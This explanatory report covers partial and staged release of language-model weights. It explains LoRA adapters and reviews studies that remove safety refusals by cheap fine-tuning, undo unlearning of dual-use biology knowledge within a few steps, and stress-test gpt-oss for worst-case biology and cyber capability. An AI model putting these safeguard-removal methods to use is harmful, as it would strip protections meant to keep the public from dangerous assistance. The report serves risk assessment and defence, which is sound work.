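# Partial and Staged Release of Model Weights: Adapters, Withheld Base Models and Misuse

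## Forms of release and how adapters work

A language model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it learned in training. Together with the model's architecture, the fixed plan of which calculation follows which, they turn an input into an output. Anyone who has both the weights and the architecture can run the model on a powerful enough computer. Developers who want other people to use a model usually either keep the weights on their own servers and answer requests through an API, or publish the weights for anyone to download. An API is an interface through which outside programs send inputs and receive outputs. In a partial release, the developer publishes some of the parameters needed to run the model and withholds the rest.

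People look for partial forms of release because full release cannot be undone. According to *AI Model Weights*, a report on open models by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), once the weights are fully released, users can run the model on their own machines and change it in ways its developer never planned, while the developer loses control over the model and can no longer see what people do with it. A hosting site can take the files down, but by then copies are in circulation. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server to shut down.

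Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading the model more than three million times a month. A developer who publishes weights also cannot rely on filters outside the model to block harmful answers. Nobody can enforce such a filter on a copy that runs on someone else's machine, as Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?*.

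The same facts are also the argument for open weights. A hospital can run the model without sending patient data to a vendor, and no vendor can later cut off its access. Users also get around the safeguards on hosted models with clever prompts, and sometimes by fine-tuning through the API. NTIA therefore wanted regulators to look at marginal risk, meaning the risk that published weights add to what closed models and older technology already pose. A similar test applies to partial release, which is worthwhile only if it keeps some of the benefits of open weights and some of the control that full release gives up.

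### Base models, fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a few thousand legal summaries. The model being fine-tuned is called the base model. It may be purely pretrained, meaning it has only learned to continue text, or its developer may also have trained it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. The weight difference, or delta, is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, and it has as many entries as the base model. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, that means 175 billion numbers for every new task. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) avoids this by training a small number of parameters and leaving the rest unchanged. These trained parameters, stored separately from the base model, are called an adapter.

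Early adapters were extra layers that engineers inserted into the network. The model had to compute them in sequence, which cost time: Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, measured a slowdown of 21 to 30 percent on single short inputs to a mid-sized GPT-2. Their own method, low-rank adaptation, adds no layers. It changes the weight matrices that are already there, and it has become the commonest kind of adapter. For each matrix that it adapts, the formula is

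W' = W + (α/r)BA

where

- W is the base model's weight matrix, with d rows and k columns, which stays frozen throughout;
- W' is the adapted matrix, of the same size;
- B is a tall, thin matrix with d rows and r columns;
- A is a short, wide matrix with r rows and k columns;
- r is the rank, a small whole number that the trainer picks beforehand;
- α (alpha) is a constant that sets how strongly the correction counts. Dividing it by r spares the trainer from retuning other settings whenever r changes.

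Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the base model. Training changes only A and B.

For an input x, the base layer computes Wx, and the adapted layer computes Wx + (α/r)BAx. Multiplying x by A reduces it to r numbers, and each number scales one fixed direction in the layer's output, given by a column of B. A rank-8 adapter can therefore change that layer's output only along eight directions. The rest of the output comes from W, and x itself comes from earlier layers, except at the start of the network. An adapter is a correction to one particular model, and the adapter file does not contain that model.

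Hu and colleagues hypothesised that so few directions are enough because the change a model undergoes in fine-tuning has a low "intrinsic rank", even where the weights themselves do not. They found that a rank of one or two could suffice on GPT-3, whose matrices can have a rank of up to 12,288. They tested tasks such as summarising chats and turning questions into database queries, so it remains unclear how much such a small module can help with a skill that the base model lacks.

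### Why adapters are cheap

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4096 by 4096 as a typical size for a weight matrix. A matrix of that size has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-8 adapter for it consists of two smaller matrices, B and A, each with 4096 × 8 = 32,768 entries. The adapter therefore has 65,536 entries, or 0.39 percent of the number in the original matrix.

For a square matrix the fraction is 2r/d, so at a given rank it shrinks as models grow wider. With GPT-3's width of 12,288 and a rank of 4, it is about 0.065 percent. Hu and colleagues also adapted only two of the matrices in each layer, and their GPT-3 adapter took up 35 megabytes, one ten-thousandth of the full model's 350 gigabytes. Storing a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 as one base plus a hundred adapters takes about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

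Adapters also reduce the memory needed for training, though by a smaller factor. The usual training algorithm keeps running averages for every number it adjusts, and frozen weights need none. In the GPT-3 experiment, this cut memory use from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Memory use stays that high because the base must still be loaded, both while the adapter trains and whenever anyone uses it afterwards. A developer who publishes the adapter and withholds the base is relying on this difference in size, since the adapter is small enough to share easily but doesn't work without the much larger base.

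Merging means adding the adapter to the base weights W and storing the result as an ordinary full model. Subtracting the adapter from the merged model recovers W, so a developer who wants to withhold the base model cannot publish both the merged model and the adapter.

### Six forms of release

Developers were already releasing models by degrees when Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options along what she called a gradient. Looking at systems from 2018 to 2022, she set out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. Towards the open end outsiders can audit and study a system more easily, and its developer finds misuse harder to control. Her levels concern whole models. Several later arrangements hand over a piece of one, or all of it in a restricted form, and these fit between API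 access and download. Ordered by what the recipient ends up holding, the forms are these:

| Form of release | What the recipient holds | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Inference through an API | Outputs | All weights |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Outputs, plus a say in the training | All base weights, often the adapter too |
| Adapter only | The matrices A and B | The base model |
| Some layers only | Part of the network | The remaining layers |
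| Locked weights | A restricted or altered set of weights | A key, or the original weights |
| Full weights | Everything needed to run the model | No part of the model |

Inference, the first row, means running a finished model. With this form of access, the developer can log requests, limit their rate and block users. Zingg and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Google's Gemini 3 as models that outsiders can use only this way.

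With hosted fine-tuning, the user supplies the data and the provider's machines do the training. Tinker, a service from the US company Thinking Machines, trains LoRA adapters for open-weight models on the company's own clusters, as The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* reported. According to the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*, the user decides what goes into each batch and how fast the model learns, but does not handle the hardware. The provider decides how long this access lasts. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on May 7, 2026, and under the timetable in its *Deprecations*, even active customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

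Publishing only the adapter is common, mostly for reasons unrelated to misuse. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes the growing number of ready-made LoRA modules on the sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai. The course notes *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) advise beginners who have fine-tuned Google's Gemma to publish only the adapter and a small configuration file by default. Conmy's *Hereditary Weights*, a repository of experimental models, also leaves the base weights out of its adapter folders, so users load the right base first. In the Gemma exercise, leaving out the base saves disk space but offers no protection against misuse, because anyone can download the base elsewhere. An adapter published alone is a partial release in this report's sense only when the base is unavailable.

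If a developer releases only some of a model's layers, users need a connection to the developer's server to run the model. Casper and colleagues call this split deployment. Part of the network runs on the user's device and part on the server, and intermediate results pass between them. This is slow because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token requires another exchange between the two. Most research on split deployment has had other aims, such as fitting large models onto small devices or hiding users' inputs from the server.

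Locked weights are the most varied group. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general definition, in which a procedure takes the original weights and, optionally, a private key, and produces a different set of weights for publication. Users run the published weights with a separate procedure. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) proposes a scheme without a key, in which the developer replaces some of the weights with a mathematical expansion of them. The Tiered Language Models in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) use a secret key, which is a list of positions to swap among about 5 percent of the parameters. The published file is complete and runs as an ordinary model, but anyone who makes the swaps gets a second model with abilities that the first does not show.

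In July 2026 Thinking Machines put the full weights of its first model, Inkling, on Hugging Face and at the same time offered the model for fine-tuning on Tinker, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Releasing full weights is still less than what Solaiman calls fully open, which also includes the training data and code.

Having more of a model's components does not always let a person do more with it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish availability (whether a component has been released) from access (whether a given person can use it). Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, but even in a compressed format, running them locally takes at least eight data-centre processors at about $25,000 each. A student can therefore do more with such a model through an API account than by downloading the weights.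 The adapter-only row is a more extreme case, because the recipient has weights but cannot generate any text with them without a base model.

### Which parts, and in what order

Partial release concerns which parameters a developer releases, whereas in a staged release the developer controls when and to whom, widening access in steps and deciding at each one whether to continue. Solaiman made staged release a separate level on the gradient, which is slightly awkward because it describes movement between the other levels. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop, distinguishes "staged releases" from "component-level releases", though its components also include training data and evaluation tools, among others.

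Staged and partial release can occur separately or together. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019, but each size was a complete model, so the release was staged and never partial. A company that publishes an adapter and intends to withhold the base model permanently has made a partial release with only one stage. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes the most common staged plan, in which developers offer an API first and release the weights later if they are confident by then that the risk is minimal. Casper and colleagues suggest split deployment as a possible step in between, which would make the release both staged and partial.

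### Who holds which base

What an adapter is worth to someone depends on the base that this person has. Three cases need separate treatment.

The first actor has no base model. For this person, A and B are just two tables of numbers, and any remaining danger lies in what the person might learn from them about the model they came from.

The second has an approximate base, a model that resembles the withheld one. It might be a compressed copy, an earlier or later version, a model trained to imitate the original's outputs (distillation), or an independently trained model of similar design. If its matrices have different dimensions from the original's, B and A do not fit. If they do fit, the addition in the LoRA formula still produces a model, but only experiments can show whether that model behaves as the adapter's maker intended. The security of adapter-only release depends on whether it does.

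The third actor has the exact base model, so the adapter works. This actor may have obtained the base without any lapse by the adapter's developer, for instance because it was always public. The base may also have leaked. Solaiman records that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developers opened it as a hosted service. Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service are a borderline case. They don't have the base, but they can train against the exact model for as long as the provider allows it and notices nothing wrong.

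### Two kinds of harm

Casper and colleagues write that people can fine-tune open models "to remove safeguards or add harmful capabilities". These two tasks require different things from the person doing the fine-tuning, though discussions of misuse often treat them as one danger.

A model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it, because training it to decline leaves the knowledge in its weights. Removing the refusals only requires changing how readily the model answers, which researchers have repeatedly done at low cost. When an adapter is used to do this, the resulting harm depends on the base model's capabilities, since the adapter adds almost none of its own.

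How hard it is to give a model a dangerous skill through fine-tuning depends on why the base model lacks it. If the developer filtered the relevant texts out of the training data, fine-tuning has to supply the knowledge, and the attacker needs good material to train on. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how serious an obstacle this is. If the developer instead suppressed a skill the model had already learned, a little training may be enough to restore it, which is closer to removing refusals than to teaching a new skill.

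The difference affects what a developer should withhold. To guard against adapters that remove refusals, a developer should withhold the base model, because these adapters can only expose capabilities the base already has. If the hazardous skill is instead in a small module that the developer built on top of a harmless public model, the developer should withhold the module.

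## What small-module fine-tuning can change in a model

An adapter with less than one percent of a model's parameters can stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Teaching the model a dangerous subject it knows little about is harder and depends more on the adapter's size and how much training material is available.

Fine-tuning can easily remove a model's refusals because the knowledge it refuses to share is still in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues (2023), who described what fine-tuning usually adds as a "wrapper" around capabilities that hardly change.

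Refusing also seems to depend on something fairly simple inside the model. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) offers two ways to remove refusal. A user can fine-tune the model on examples of compliance, or suppress the activations (intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to its output) that go with refusing. If suppressing some activations is enough, a LoRA adapter, which adjusts each layer along only a few directions, can plausibly remove refusal too.

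### How much an adapter has to learn

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) gives a rough estimate of how much an adapter can store. Earlier research estimated that a neural network can store at most about 2 bits per parameter. Memorising a text dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token, because a language model can already predict much of any ordinary text. A rank-1 adapter on all the weight matrices of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, adds about 3 million parameters, so it could store about 6 million bits.

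Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. If each pair were 500 tokens long, the set would contain about 25,000 bits, less than half a percent of what the rank-1 adapter can hold.

Reinforcement learning needs even less adapter capacity per token. The model attempts a task, receives a score, and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Thinking Machines estimates that each score supplies about one bit, however long the attempt. It trained Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 bits in all, and a rank-1 adapter matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning. One limit relevant to misuse is that a model that never succeeds at a task gets the same score on every attempt, so it has nothing to learn from. Reinforcement learning works best on skills the base model already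 partly has.

Teaching a model a whole field from raw text is a different task. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B, using two huge collections of code and mathematical web pages and two much smaller sets of questions and answers. It scored the models by the fraction of problems they solved on either HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, or GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

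| Training data | Test | Best LoRA at rank 256 | Best full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, up to 20 billion tokens | HumanEval | 0.224 | 0.263 |
| Mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | GSM8K | 0.203 | 0.293 |
| Programming questions and answers, 73 million tokens | HumanEval | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| Maths questions and answers, 103 million tokens | GSM8K | 0.634 | 0.642 |

When trained on the question sets, a high-rank adapter does about as well as full fine-tuning. When trained on billions of tokens of raw text, it falls behind, and the gap grows as training continues. This is consistent with the adapter's limited capacity. A rank-256 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, has 0.70 billion parameters and can store about 1.4 billion bits, while 20 billion tokens of code could contain up to 20 billion bits.

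Storage is probably only part of the explanation, though. A rank-64 adapter should have had ample room for the 73 million tokens of programming questions, yet it scored 0.417 after four passes through the data, well short of full fine-tuning's best of 0.497. Biderman and colleagues also found that the weight changes from full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than a typical adapter's. Hu and colleagues had hypothesised that such changes have a low rank, but they had worked with easier tasks. Thinking Machines is more optimistic about adapters, partly because it measured how well the models predicted text, while Biderman and colleagues checked whether the programs worked.

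### Removing refusals

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) was an early demonstration of how cheaply safety training can be removed. Llama 2 70B was the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and Meta had invested heavily in the safety training of its chat version. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter for the chat version on synthetic harmful instructions and answers. They used one GPU and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the data.

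They then gave both versions 783 prompts from seven categories of misuse. The original model refused 744 of them, or 95 percent, while the model with the adapter refused 5, or 0.6 percent. They also asked 103 questions about copyright, which the training data did not cover. Including these raises the adapted model's refusal rate to 1.9 percent, or about a dozen refusals on copyright. The adapter had evidently weakened refusals well beyond the topics in its training data.

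The model kept its other abilities. Its score went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. However, a refusal rate only measures how often a model declines, and an answer that complies with a harmful request can still be wrong or useless. Lermen and colleagues withheld their adapter, their dataset and the exact method.

Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, needed even less data. They got past the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with ten examples, according to Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. OpenAI had never published the model's weights, but Qi and colleagues used the company's public fine-tuning service, so withholding the base did not prevent the attack. They also found, as Lermen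 and colleagues report, that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken safety training. A customer who only wants a model that is better at an ordinary task may end up with one that refuses less.

The consequences of removing a model's refusals depend on the model. Dombrowski and colleagues measured this on Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They multiplied each model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio by the share of dangerous biology requests it complied with, and they call the product the model's effective dangerous capability. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in making weapons. The safety gap is how much effective dangerous capability rises when someone removes the safeguards.

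Removing the safeguards mainly changes the second number, compliance, which rose sharply. The larger models already knew more of the answers, so the gap widened with model size. The measure is crude because each WMDP-Bio question has four options, so a model that knows nothing and complies with everything would still score about 0.25. But it separates the effect of the fine-tuning from the knowledge already in the base model, and the same 51 examples did more damage on a more capable model.

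### Knowledge that developers try to delete

Some researchers try to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which they call unlearning. Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to try to remove knowledge of dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications, from Llama 3 8B Instruct. They then tested the resulting models with five attacks that used only prompts and six that changed the model's weights or activations.

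Before unlearning, the model scored 0.70 on WMDP-Bio. ELM, one of the more successful unlearning methods, lowered this to 0.24, about what guessing would give. The best prompt-based attack raised the score only to 0.38, but the best attack that modified the model raised it to 0.71, slightly above the original score. For another method, representation rerouting, the score rose from 0.26 to 0.66. Fine-tuning attacks were especially effective, and Che and colleagues could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps, where each step is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples. Sixteen steps are far too few to teach a model a branch of biology, so nearly all of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

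One method, Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), did better. A model treated with it scored only 0.36 after the strongest attack. But TAR also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 0.78 to 0.12 and left it often struggling to produce fluent text.

People who invent such defences often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers did the testing, the best safeguards held for only several hundred steps. They add that even several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence that forces an attacker to train ten times longer therefore adds little expense, unless the attacker also needs more data.

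### Knowledge the base never had

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning dual-use biology by filtering documents related to it out of the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of them. The stricter version removed 8 to 9 percent of all documents. They saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

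The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on biology papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The models remained resistant throughout, more than ten times longer than models with safeguards added after pretraining. One such safeguard was circuit breaking, which trains LoRA adapters to disrupt the model's processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned on WikiText, a harmless collection of Wikipedia articles. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

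The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, or roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good training material to be the real obstacle. The WMDP data and tests, which are deliberately harmless, cost over $200,000 to make, and they guess that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find real experts. Casper and colleagues are less sure that the need for data would delay an attacker for long. Nobody has measured how much effort it takes to make a dangerous dataset or how well a model would learn from a poor one.

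Filtering also has weaknesses, because a model can use a fact it never learned if someone pastes the relevant paper into the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using supplied facts, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents at once. O'Brien and colleagues point out that where such documents are easy to find, a person could read them without the model, so the model may add little.

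Filtering is also much less effective against bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge. When other researchers removed toxic text from the training data, the resulting models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to insult someone, or to agree to a harmful request, from almost any text because neither requires precise information. Facts about a particular virus, by contrast, come from a small set of documents, which a developer can leave out.

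These results come from small models without instruction training, and the tests were multiple choice. Someone with better data or a cleverer attack might do considerably more.

### A well-funded attack on gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the fullest public test of what an expert attacker might achieve, reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Before the company released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model, mostly with reinforcement learning, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary with a strong technical team and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

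The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without lowering its score on GPQA, a difficult science test. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and to answer questions from specialist datasets. Because the model lagged furthest behind human experts in troubleshooting, they built a set of laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find.

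The two parts of this effort had very different results. On a test that asked for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 percent. On troubleshooting protocols, the fine-tuned model still fell short of the experts despite the targeted training. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the overall improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and browser use.

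In cybersecurity, the original model had never declined any of the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Training on 264 hacking exercises raised its score on professional-level problems only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The failures were mostly general, such as mismanaging time or giving up too early on a promising approach, and more training on hacking problems did little to fix them.

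OpenAI had also removed some hazardous material from the pretraining data of gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. To see whether this mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. After the same anti-refusal training, the two models performed about equally well in biology. Casper and colleagues take the contrast with *Deep Ignorance* as a sign that the effect of filtering depends heavily on how a developer does it. Halving the text on a subject may still leave plenty for a model to learn from.

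Overall, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3, a stronger OpenAI model, in OpenAI's internal tests. The two were about level in biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss added little to the risk from existing open models. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and the result applies only to that model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and their tools basic. They also warn that if progress continues, even small open models might reach the level OpenAI classes as High risk.

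### Would it help to allow only adapters?

A company that offers hosted fine-tuning could let customers train only adapters, hoping to limit the harm they can do. Nobody can impose that restriction on someone who has the base weights.

The rule would do very little to prevent the removal of refusals, as the Llama 2 experiment showed. Che and colleagues attacked their unlearned models with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. In a statistical analysis of all eleven attacks, these two grouped separately from the rest, which suggests that models vulnerable to one tended to be vulnerable to the other. O'Brien and colleagues ran two attacks of each kind, and the filtered models resisted all four. They report the results as a single average, which doesn't show which kind came closer to succeeding.

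The restriction has more effect on an attacker who wants to teach the model a large new subject. In the Python experiment, a rank-256 adapter needed 20 billion tokens to reach roughly the score that full fine-tuning reached with 4 billion. In mathematics, the best adapter never matched the score that full fine-tuning reached with 4 billion tokens.

But few attackers will have billions of tokens of good material on a dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues used biology papers totalling about 150 million tokens and went through them twice. By Thinking Machines' arithmetic, memorising all of them would take around 75 million parameters, or an adapter of rank 25 to 30 on a model like Llama 3.1 8B. Biderman and colleagues routinely tested higher ranks. An attacker is therefore likely to run out of data before filling the adapter.

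A provider could cap an adapter's rank at a very low number, or allow changes to only some of the layers. Thinking Machines found that adapters confined to the attention matrices, which Hu and colleagues originally chose, learned more slowly than adapters of about the same size in the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's parameters. Such limits would make fine-tuning harder for every customer, including honest ones. They would probably do nothing to prevent the removal of refusals, because a model has to learn so little to stop refusing.

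Adapters can even suit an attacker better than full fine-tuning, because someone who removes a model's refusals usually wants to keep its other skills, and LoRA tends to disturb these less. After training on 20 billion tokens of Python, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 0.545 on three tests of general reasoning and common sense, compared with 0.617 for the model with a rank-256 adapter. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found the same tendency when both methods had learned the new task equally well, though at high learning rates LoRA could forget more.

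LoRA reduces computation as well as memory use. For a square weight matrix with N rows, full fine-tuning needs about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to run the model forward, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers, and N² to work out how to change the matrix. LoRA skips the last step because it leaves the matrix frozen, but it adds 6Nr multiplications for its own two small matrices, where r is the rank. With N at 4096 and a rank of 8, LoRA needs about 33.8 million multiplications instead of 50.3 million, or about one third fewer.

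### What this means for partial release

How dangerous an adapter is depends largely on the knowledge already in its base model. Anyone deciding whether to publish an adapter that removes refusals should therefore test it on the most capable base model it works with, and enable web access and other tools during the test. A developer who withholds a base model because of its dangerous knowledge should also assume that the model's refusals will not last if the weights leak or customers can fine-tune it without oversight.

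A small adapter can still be harmful, though. At 2 bits per parameter, the rank-256 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B could store up to 1.4 billion bits, several times the amount needed to memorise the biology papers in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. If a developer trained such an adapter on a large body of hazardous text, much of the danger could be in the adapter itself.

Withholding such an adapter while publishing its base works only if the base really lacks the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models suggest that a developer can achieve this for some subjects by removing the relevant text before pretraining. If the developer instead trained on everything and applied unlearning afterwards, an attacker might recover the knowledge from the public base in 16 steps, without the withheld adapter.

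## Releasing adapters without the base model

If the dangerous knowledge is in the base model, a developer can withhold the base and publish only the adapter. In *Understanding Apple’s On-Device and Server Foundation Models release* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits calls an adapter "effectively a diff against the original model weights". A diff is a file that lists only the changes between two versions of something.

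Without the base model, a person can read every number in an adapter file but cannot run it, because the file contains the B and A of the LoRA formula but not W. Setting W to zero would not give a weaker version of the model, because a layer with a rank-8 adapter would respond to only eight directions in its input, layers without an adapter would produce nothing, and the table that turns words into numbers would usually be missing.

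Anyone who has the exact base model can apply the adapter to reproduce the fine-tuned model, which will behave as it does on the developer's servers, apart from rounding differences. If they have only an approximate copy of the base, the result depends on how closely the copy resembles the original.

### The LLaMA weight differences of 2023

In the spring of 2023, several groups published fine-tuned versions of LLaMA without the base model, for legal reasons. LLaMA is a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta released it on 24 February 2023, according to the AI company Sapling. Researchers could apply for the weights, and the licence ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network, where people could get them without asking Meta.

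On 13 March 2023, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models announced Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. The center released the training recipe and data with the announcement, Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), and promised to release the weights later. The difference between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's appeared on 13 April, according to the listing Featherless' *tatsu-lab/alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023). Users converted Meta's weights to a standard format and ran a short script that added the difference. Stanford explains on the download page that this recovered the original Alpaca-7B.

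Vicuna followed the same pattern. A team from four American universities, working under the name LMSYS, trained this chatbot in March and April 2023 on conversations that users had shared. LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* warns that the "delta model" cannot be used directly. Applying the delta took about 30 gigabytes of ordinary computer memory and no training. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, records that CarperAI also published its StableVicuna-13B as a delta.

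These files were full-size weight differences and not small adapters, but they depend on the base in the same way.

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project whose first major release came on 15 April, released its 30-billion-parameter model as a different kind of file. Its developers combined the fine-tuned model with the original LLaMA files using XOR, an operation that compares two files bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Applying XOR to the resulting file and the same LLaMA files restores the fine-tuned model exactly.

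A release made with XOR needs a more exact copy of the base model than one made with subtraction. Suppose F is the fine-tuned model, B the true base and B* a slightly different copy. Adding the difference F − B to B* gives F + (B* − B), so each weight is wrong only by the difference between the two bases. With XOR, every bit that differs between B and B* flips a bit in the result. Some of those bits set a number's sign or order of magnitude, so a small mismatch can turn a weight of 0.01 into an enormous number. OpenAssistant's instructions included checksums, which are short codes that show whether two files are identical. Some Windows users reported that they could not get the process to work.

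A compressed copy of LLaMA therefore can't be used to decode the XOR file. Such copies are easy to find. *llama 30b GGUF*, a public upload on Hugging Face, has the 30-billion-parameter base in several compressed sizes, the smallest 13.5 gigabytes. But the leaked weights were exact copies, and someone who had them could rebuild Alpaca, Vicuna and OpenAssistant's model in full. By the time people were writing guides, finding the base was routine. In the tutorial *Getting Vicuna Weights*, the step is to download LLaMA weights from Hugging Face.

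The groups had kept to Meta's licence, and LMSYS stopped releasing weight differences, or deltas, once it could. It published *vicuna 7b v1.5*, which is based on Llama 2, under Meta's newer and more permissive licence. In a later version of its instructions, LMSYS says that applying a delta is necessary only for its first weights.

The episode is a limited test of secrecy. None of these groups was trying to keep a dangerous model from the public, and nobody seems to have counted how many people rebuilt the models from leaked weights. Meta had also sent LLaMA to many outside researchers, which made a leak far more likely than if it had kept the weights on its own servers, so the episode is weak evidence of how often a withheld base model will leak.

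A published weight difference is protected only while the base model stays secret, and whoever publishes the difference may have no control over that. Stanford, for example, could do nothing about Meta's weights. The risk also has no end date, because someone can save an adapter while the base is secure and use it if the base leaks years later.

Withholding Alpaca's weight difference as well would have achieved little, because Stanford had already published the 52,000 training examples, so people with the leaked base model could repeat the fine-tuning themselves.

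### What an adapter reveals by itself

An adapter reveals part of the base model's architecture even to someone who lacks the base. The shapes of the matrices B and A reveal the dimensions of every base matrix that the adapter changes, and the file also shows how many layers the adapter covers.

An outsider can often use an adapter's layer count and width to estimate the size of the whole model, which companies frequently keep private. In models built like GPT-3, the number of parameters is roughly 12 × layers × width². An adapter for GPT-3 would show 96 layers with a width of 12,288, so the rule gives 174 billion parameters, close to the true 175 billion.

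The values in the file show which layers changed most, though they need some processing first. Doubling a column of B and halving the matching row of A leaves the product BA as it was, so two files can look quite different and have the same effect. More generally, for any invertible r-by-r matrix G,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove this ambiguity by rewriting the product as a sum:

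BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

where

- vₖ is a direction in the layer's input that the adapter responds to;
- uₖ is the direction in which it then pushes the layer's output;
- σₖ (sigma) is the strength of that push, also called a singular value.

A singular value decomposition splits an adapter's weight update into directions and their strengths, using only the adapter's matrices A and B. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict facts about an adapter from these directions and strengths, without running the base model.

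In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) used the strengths alone to estimate the number of images used to fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion. A model fine-tuned on fewer images overfits faster, and its weights change more. For each layer of an unknown adapter, the researchers found the closest match among the same layers of adapters whose number of training images was known. They then took the most common number across the layers as their estimate.

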